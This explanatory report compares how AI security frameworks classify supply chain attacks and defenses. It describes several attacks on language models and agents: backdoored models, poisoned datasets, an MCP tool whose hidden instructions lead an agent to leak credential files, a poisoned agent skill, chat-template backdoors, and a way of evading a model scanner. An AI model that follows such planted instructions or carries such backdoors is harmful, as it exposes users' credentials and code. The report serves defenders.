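OWASP removed plugins from the LLM list's supply chain entry in 2025, but it now covers their successors in a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published that December. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools it can call and memory that lasts between sessions. Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, describes the lists as securing the model layer and the execution layer, and argues that organizations need both.

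The agentic list's supply chain entry is ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. It covers models and datasets, as well as tools, prompt templates, MCP servers, other agents and the registries where agents find them. OWASP is mainly concerned that an agent may find and load a tool in the middle of a task, whereas a conventional application gets most of its components before release, when a team can review them. An attacker could change a tool's description after the review, and the agent would read the new version the next time it connected.

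OWASP advises organizations to allow only approved tools, pin their versions, verify signatures and run them in isolation. It also recommends an emergency switch that disables a compromised tool everywhere at once. In the case of the fake Postmark server, one of the entry's examples, pinning the version would have protected a developer who had installed one of the fifteen harmless releases, but not someone who first installed the package after it became malicious.

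The LLM list covers bad tools in part. Eric notes that its Excessive Agency entry includes a malicious or compromised tool that the model called earlier as a possible trigger. But that entry is about limiting the damage, so the agentic list is the better source for a team that wants advice on choosing and checking tools.

### Google's SAIF risk map

SAIF has no single supply chain entry. Its risk map divides an AI system into four components:

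- **Data** covers the original sources, the filtering and processing, and the resulting training data.
- **Infrastructure** covers the code, storage and systems used to train and serve a model.
- **Model** covers the model itself and the handling of its inputs and outputs.
- **Application** covers the product that people use, along with any agents and plugins connected to it.

For each risk, the map shows where it enters the system, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. These can be different places. For example, poisoned data might enter through a data source, and its effect might show up only when the finished model answers a question.

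Google also assigns responsibility for each risk to model creators, model consumers or both. Creators train or develop models, for themselves or for others, and consumers build products with them. A company can be both, for instance if it trains a downloaded model further and puts it in an app. The division helps a small company see which controls it can apply itself and which it has to ask a supplier about.

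The closest match to a supply chain entry in Google SAIF is Model Source Tampering, which means altering a model's source code, dependencies or weights. This category is broader than supply chain attacks because the attacker can be an insider at the company that makes the model, as well as an outsider who works through the supply chain. Google also includes backdoors in a model's architecture (the design of its calculations), which can survive even if all the weights are retrained.

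Google lists four controls for Model Source Tampering. Secure-by-default ML tooling means choosing frameworks, libraries and hardware that are safe without special configuration. Integrity management lets a team verify that nobody has altered its data, models or code during development and deployment. Access controls limit who inside the organization can reach those assets, and inventory management tracks what the organization has and where it uses it. Access controls are the most useful against an insider, but they don't help with a model that was compromised before it arrived. For that, a team would depend on integrity checks and an inventory that shows where the model is running.

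Responsibility for Model Source Tampering falls on model creators. This makes sense for training code and weights, which a consumer usually can't control. But a consumer chooses where to download a model and whether to compare its hash with the publisher's, so a company that only uses other people's models should still check the source and the hash.

Data Poisoning is a separate risk in SAIF and includes deleting training data as well as altering or adding it. Its controls include cleaning the training data, which is not among the four controls for Model Source Tampering. Unauthorized Training Data is another separate risk, which covers training on data that the builder has no right to use, for example because of a license or a user's privacy choices, even if the data is accurate and has not been tampered with. OWASP includes a similar licensing problem in its supply chain entry.

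SAIF puts plugins and libraries that interact with a finished model under another risk, Insecure Integrated Component. Model Source Tampering therefore leaves out much of what OWASP includes in its agentic supply chain entry.

Google announced SAIF 2.0 in October 2025, adding guidance and a risk map for agents. It also gave the risk map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that Google helped found. In *AI Security Moves to Blast Radius Containment*, Blake (2026) mentions a January 2026 update, but in connection with advice on inspecting prompts and outputs, not supply chains.

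### Signing and provenance in practice

Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024) explains how a team can implement SAIF's integrity control. It compares training to building ordinary software, with data and code as the inputs and a model as the output. Google therefore applies two existing tools to models. Sigstore lets a publisher sign a file and a user check the signature. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for recording how a file was made and protecting that record from tampering.

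Provenance is most useful when someone discovers a problem after training. If a researcher finds poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with good provenance records can look up every model it trained on that dataset. Without those records, it would have to rely on employees' memories or test each model for a backdoor that it might not find.

The Coalition for Secure AI took this further in *Signing ML Artifacts* (June 2025), which sets out three levels an organization can reach in turn. At the first, the organization signs each artifact so that users can detect changes. At the second, it links the signatures so that users can trace a finished model back through the datasets and models it came from. At the third, it adds signed, machine-readable statements, for example about how a model was trained or tested, and sets rules that automatically reject artifacts without the required statements.

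This gives a small team somewhere to start, since signing files is much easier than documenting a model's whole history. The third level also helps people who forget to check signatures, whom signing alone doesn't protect. But even automatic rules depend on the signer. In the second of LiteLLM's two compromises, in October 2026, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious version, so a rule that accepted any valid LiteLLM signature would presumably have let it through.

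## Where the five frameworks disagree

Of the five cases in the table, only PoisonGPT would go under a supply chain heading in nearly every framework. "Own" marks a placement the framework's publisher made. The other placements follow from the published definitions, and another analyst might reasonably place some cases differently.

| Case | Microsoft and Berkman Klein | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Google SAIF |
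|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | No clear entry | No clear entry | AI Software (AML.T0010.001) | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | Insecure Integrated Component |
| PoisonGPT | Attacking the ML supply chain (9) | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Model (AML.T0010.003), own | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026); own in 2025, as LLM03 | Model Source Tampering |
| Expired dataset domains | Poisoning (2) | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013), own | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) and Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115.000), own | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) and Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Data Poisoning |
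| Container registry | No clear entry | Model poisoning (NISTAML.051), if the attacker alters a model | Container Registry (AML.T0010.004), own | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | Model Source Tampering, if the attacker alters a model |
| Postmark | No clear entry | No clear entry | AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005), own | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), own | Insecure Integrated Component |

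NIST has no entry for LiteLLM or Postmark because neither attack exploited the way a model learns. Microsoft's closest entry, number 11, covers an attacker who exploits an accidental bug in a dependency, but in both cases someone deliberately wrote the malicious code.

LiteLLM is the hardest case to classify. Trend Micro found that the wider campaign "did not specifically target AI infrastructure" and reached LiteLLM through ordinary developer tools, which supports leaving it out of an ML taxonomy. But Trend Micro also notes that services like LiteLLM hold many API keys and cloud credentials in one place, which makes them valuable to attackers. An incident responder has to know which keys to replace, so ATLAS's classification by component is probably more useful here.

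### Is poisoned data a supply chain attack?

MITRE gives data its own supply chain sub-technique because "every AI project will require some form of data" and many projects use public datasets. The sub-technique even covers a dataset that carries conventional malware and has no effect on what a model learns.

Microsoft and Google classify poisoning separately from supply chain attacks. Microsoft's entry covers anything that contaminates training, whether or not a supplier was involved, and Google doesn't link its Data Poisoning risk to suppliers either. One practical reason for the separation is that cleaning the training data doesn't fix tampered code or weights.

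Microsoft's Tay chatbot is a good argument for separating data poisoning from supply chain attacks. Twitter users corrupted Tay by talking to it, so Microsoft had no supplier to vet and no published file to check. MITRE still records Tay under the data sub-technique of supply chain compromise. It does the same for a case in which someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to a platform, poisoning the data used to train malware classifiers.

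MITRE doesn't use that sub-technique for the expired domains, although a stranger who can change part of a public dataset seems a much clearer example of a compromised source. Its record of the case lists buying the domains, poisoning the data and publishing it, then the damage to the dataset and to any model trained on it. MITRE gave PoisonGPT a supply chain label even though it was also an exercise, so the omission can't be because the researchers harmed nobody. A count of the supply chain cases in ATLAS will therefore include Tay but not the expired domains.

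NIST describes data poisoning as a supply chain attack in its text but doesn't index it as one, and this has already affected other documents. Supply chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies labels data poisoning with five NIST codes, none of which is under NIST's supply chain heading. A reader who searched the guidance for that heading's code would find the risks to models but not data poisoning.

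OWASP's split between two entries duplicates some material, but it prompts a team to check both the source and the resulting model.

For a defender, the choice mostly affects who does the work. A platform team responsible for "the supply chain" may check packages and models and assume that the data scientists are checking the datasets. The national agencies recommend holding outside data on an isolated system, testing it there for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and only then moving it to internal storage. Each team could easily assume that the other is doing this.

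### Where does the chain begin and end?

ATLAS lists hardware first, since many models run on specialized processors that an attacker could tamper with before delivery. The national agencies also include hardware, but they consider most of its risks the same as for conventional systems, apart from the extra drivers and firmware that AI processors need. NIST leaves hardware out of its supply chain category. The evidence gives little reason to prioritize hardware, as MITRE still labels the hardware sub-technique only "Feasible".

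An attack can also start with a dishonest provider. Microsoft lists attacks by such a provider separately (entries 8 and 10) and uses "supply chain" only for tampering with a hosted model. This distinction helps lawyers, because a customer has a contract with the provider but usually not with a stranger who alters a public file. For an engineer, the backdoored model is equally dangerous in both cases.

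In the container registry case, the victim owns the registry, so no supplier is at fault. MITRE still counts the attack as a supply chain compromise, because the victim would fetch the altered image as if it were the original. A team that thinks only about outside suppliers could leave its own storage open to this attack.

A model can also change after a company has chosen it. In an exercise that MITRE dates to September 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for Hugging Face author names that their owners had deleted. They registered one and uploaded a malicious model under the same author and model name as the original. Model catalogs in Google Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry still referred to models by name alone, so the catalogs supplied the replacement, and the researchers' code ran on the systems where it was deployed.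 A company that had reviewed the original model would have had no reason to review it again.

With agents, the supply chain can extend into the running application. In April 2025, Invariant Labs built a remote MCP tool whose description contained hidden instructions. Although the user had installed nothing, an agent that connected to it read credential files on the user's machine and passed their contents to the tool, which sent them to the server's operator.

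In a later exercise in January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned "skill" (a package of instructions for an agent) for the assistant ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw. O'Reilly used a script to inflate the skill's download count, and sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. O'Reilly only showed them a warning, but could have stolen their credentials.

MITRE and OWASP both count attacks through agent tools as supply chain attacks. Google treats a bad plugin as an integration problem, which also makes sense because the company that trained a model can't vet every tool a customer later connects to it. In practice, the choice affects how often a team has to check. If the supply chain ends at the download, one review before release may be enough. If it also includes remote tools and models that a system looks up by name, the team has to pin exact versions where it can and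 keep checking the rest.

### Must there be an attacker?

OWASP's supply chain entry includes outdated packages, abandoned models and broken license terms, which its readers have to deal with whether or not anyone is attacking them. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so its techniques cover the exploitation of an outdated package but not the earlier failure to update it.

Microsoft and Google take intermediate positions. Microsoft's taxonomy includes failures without an attacker but lists them separately from attacks. Google covers the use of data without permission, though not under Model Source Tampering. The national agencies list low-quality and biased data as supply chain risks, and write "None (not an intentional attack)" in place of the usual NIST code.

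OWASP's broad definition is useful early in an investigation, when nobody knows the cause. When a model file doesn't match its published hash, as happened with one in Caffe's collection, the cause may be tampering or carelessness, and a responder should stop using the file in either case. The second compromise of LiteLLM began with a mistake and ended with an attack, so strictly separating mistakes from attacks would split one incident in two.

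A narrow definition is better for statistics. If one company counts license violations as supply chain incidents and another counts only malicious tampering, their totals can't be compared. A narrow definition may also help with budgets, because under a broad one a team could spend a year updating packages and auditing licenses, and report good progress on supply chain risk, without ever testing a downloaded model. One solution is to keep a single inventory of components for both malicious and non-malicious problems, and record separately whether there is evidence of intent.

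### Check the origin, check the behavior or limit the harm?

All five frameworks give advice that could help against a bad component, but the advice relies on different defenses. Signatures, hashes and provenance records check a component's origin, tests and scanners check its behavior, and restricted permissions and isolation limit the damage if both checks fail.

Suppose a company downloads a code-writing model that its publisher deliberately trained to add a security hole whenever a request mentions a certain product name. The publisher hashed and signed the finished file before uploading it, so the company finds that the hash matches and the signature is valid. Both checks worked correctly, but they only confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, so they don't reveal the backdoor. A provenance record wouldn't reveal it either if the publisher left the backdoor out of the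 record, and a safe file format wouldn't help.

Some of the frameworks' other defenses would still help:

- **NIST** recommends treating every model as untrusted. If another person or program has to review the generated code before anyone runs it, the security hole may never reach customers.
- **OWASP** recommends red teaming for the buyer's intended use. The testers would examine code that the model writes, but would find the backdoor only if they happened to mention the product. OWASP's advice on limiting an AI system's permissions would reduce the harm if they missed it.
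- **MITRE ATLAS** recommends testing for triggers, which has the same weakness. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data from May 2026, also lists guardrails as a mitigation for supply chain compromise, because they can detect harmful code in a model's output. They might catch an obvious security hole but not a subtle one.
- **Microsoft's** companion guide recommends training sensitive models in-house. This removes the dishonest publisher but is too expensive for most companies that want a large language model.
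- **Google SAIF** helps least through its controls for Model Source Tampering. An inventory would show where the model is running once someone discovers the backdoor. But Google makes model creators responsible for this risk, and here the creator is the attacker.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest comparing several models trained on different data. A second publisher's model would probably not share a backdoor in the first, so a large difference between their answers could be a reason to investigate. The agencies admit that this takes more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses. They also suggest pruning a model (removing some of its weights), compressing it or training it further. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors, however, and NIST cites research in which they survived it.

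Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows several ways that these checks can fail, but not how often they do. In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malware, according to MITRE's record of the case. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged them. The files appeared to have been corrupted on purpose so that the malicious code ran before loading failed, and Picklescan needed to load a file completely to judge it. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner to catch this method, though MITRE warns that other methods may exist.

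Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe tested a different weakness by putting a backdoor in the template that arranges a model's instructions, leaving the weights unchanged. They tried it on eighteen models from seven families, using four programs for running models. In controlled tests, they changed the models' answers, redirected agents' use of tools, extracted sensitive data and inserted their own code into generated software. This evidence covers more models than the two Hugging Face files do, but the tests measured whether the attack works, not how well defenders detect it.

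Backdoors in the weights are harder to assess. The national agencies warn that the effectiveness of model security tools in general "can be hard to verify" and tell users to assess a tool before relying on it.

The agencies also recommend signatures but give no figure for how many published models have them. A signature check can't verify an unsigned model, so a company that required signatures would have to reject unsigned models or accept them with other precautions.

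Origin checks could still have stopped most of the five cases. Checking the publisher's name carefully would have exposed PoisonGPT, and Postmark could have told anyone who asked that it had not published the npm package. If a dataset's publisher provided hashes, users could detect replaced images. An organization that signs its own container images can detect a replacement, as long as the attacker doesn't have the signing key.

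LiteLLM is the exception. Both attacks used its real publishing process or credentials, so checking which account uploaded the package would not have helped. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware in the March attack also gave the attackers lasting access to the machine and could spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not necessarily have removed the attackers.

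It makes sense to check origins first, since this takes little work and stops impostors, and then to test components for the job they will do. Limiting the harm deserves the most effort where a component has access to something valuable, because it is the only one of these defenses that doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. This might mean restricting which tools a model can call. Restrictions on a package have to be in place before anyone installs it.

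### What crosswalks lose

An organization that uses several frameworks may want a crosswalk to save it from classifying everything several times. The 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list had links to other frameworks under each risk. In the 2026 edition, OWASP replaced them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists them as:

- MITRE ATLAS
- MITRE ATT&CK, which covers conventional attacks
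- MITRE CWE, a list of software weaknesses
- NIST AI 600-1, a profile of generative AI risks
- the NIST AI Risk Management Framework
- OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications
- OWASP's GenAI Data Security list
- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix
- OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

Of the other four frameworks compared here, only ATLAS is among the nine in OWASP's appendix. The appendix omits Google SAIF, Microsoft and Berkman Klein's taxonomy, and NIST's attack taxonomy (AI 100-2). The NIST omission is easy to miss because OWASP (2026) describes the list as mapped to "NIST", and a reader could assume that this includes the attack taxonomy. Cyber Security News names the same nine, except for the scoring system.

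OWASP also published a separate, much larger crosswalk in September, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP's summary names ATLAS, NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act among these frameworks, but doesn't mention SAIF or specify a NIST document.

The appendix maps to fixed versions of the other frameworks, so a reader can always find out what OWASP meant, but the mappings go out of date. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), and its July release replaced the separate techniques for publishing poisoned datasets and models. D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defenses, has a page for the old model technique under its old code, AML.T0058. The page lists no related artifacts, so a defender can't use it to find out what to protect.

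The national agencies first published their guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre maps the guidance as a whole to ATLAS's AI Supply Chain Compromise, but gives NIST codes for individual risks to data and models. It gives none for software, hardware or outside services. The agencies label malicious code in a saved model "Part of NISTAML.05", NIST's supply chain heading, which they use more broadly than NIST's index does.

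Even an up-to-date crosswalk loses information, because the frameworks' entries are different kinds of things. Matching two entries in one row can drop the attack stage that ATLAS records, the goal NIST uses to sort attacks, or the responsible party that Google names.

The loss grows when someone follows several matches in a row. Suppose a team matches entries by name, starting with an outdated package, which OWASP places under Supply Chain. The team matches that to AI Supply Chain Compromise in ATLAS, and then to Supply Chain Attacks in NIST, where the only attack in the index is model poisoning. Each match looks reasonable, but the team started with a missed software update and ended with a deliberately altered model. NIST's advice on finding backdoors will not help the team update the package.

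The agencies' labels "Part of" and "None" help avoid this. A team that builds its own crosswalk should record whether each match is exact, partial or missing. It should also classify each incident from the original definitions instead of following the matches from one framework to the next.
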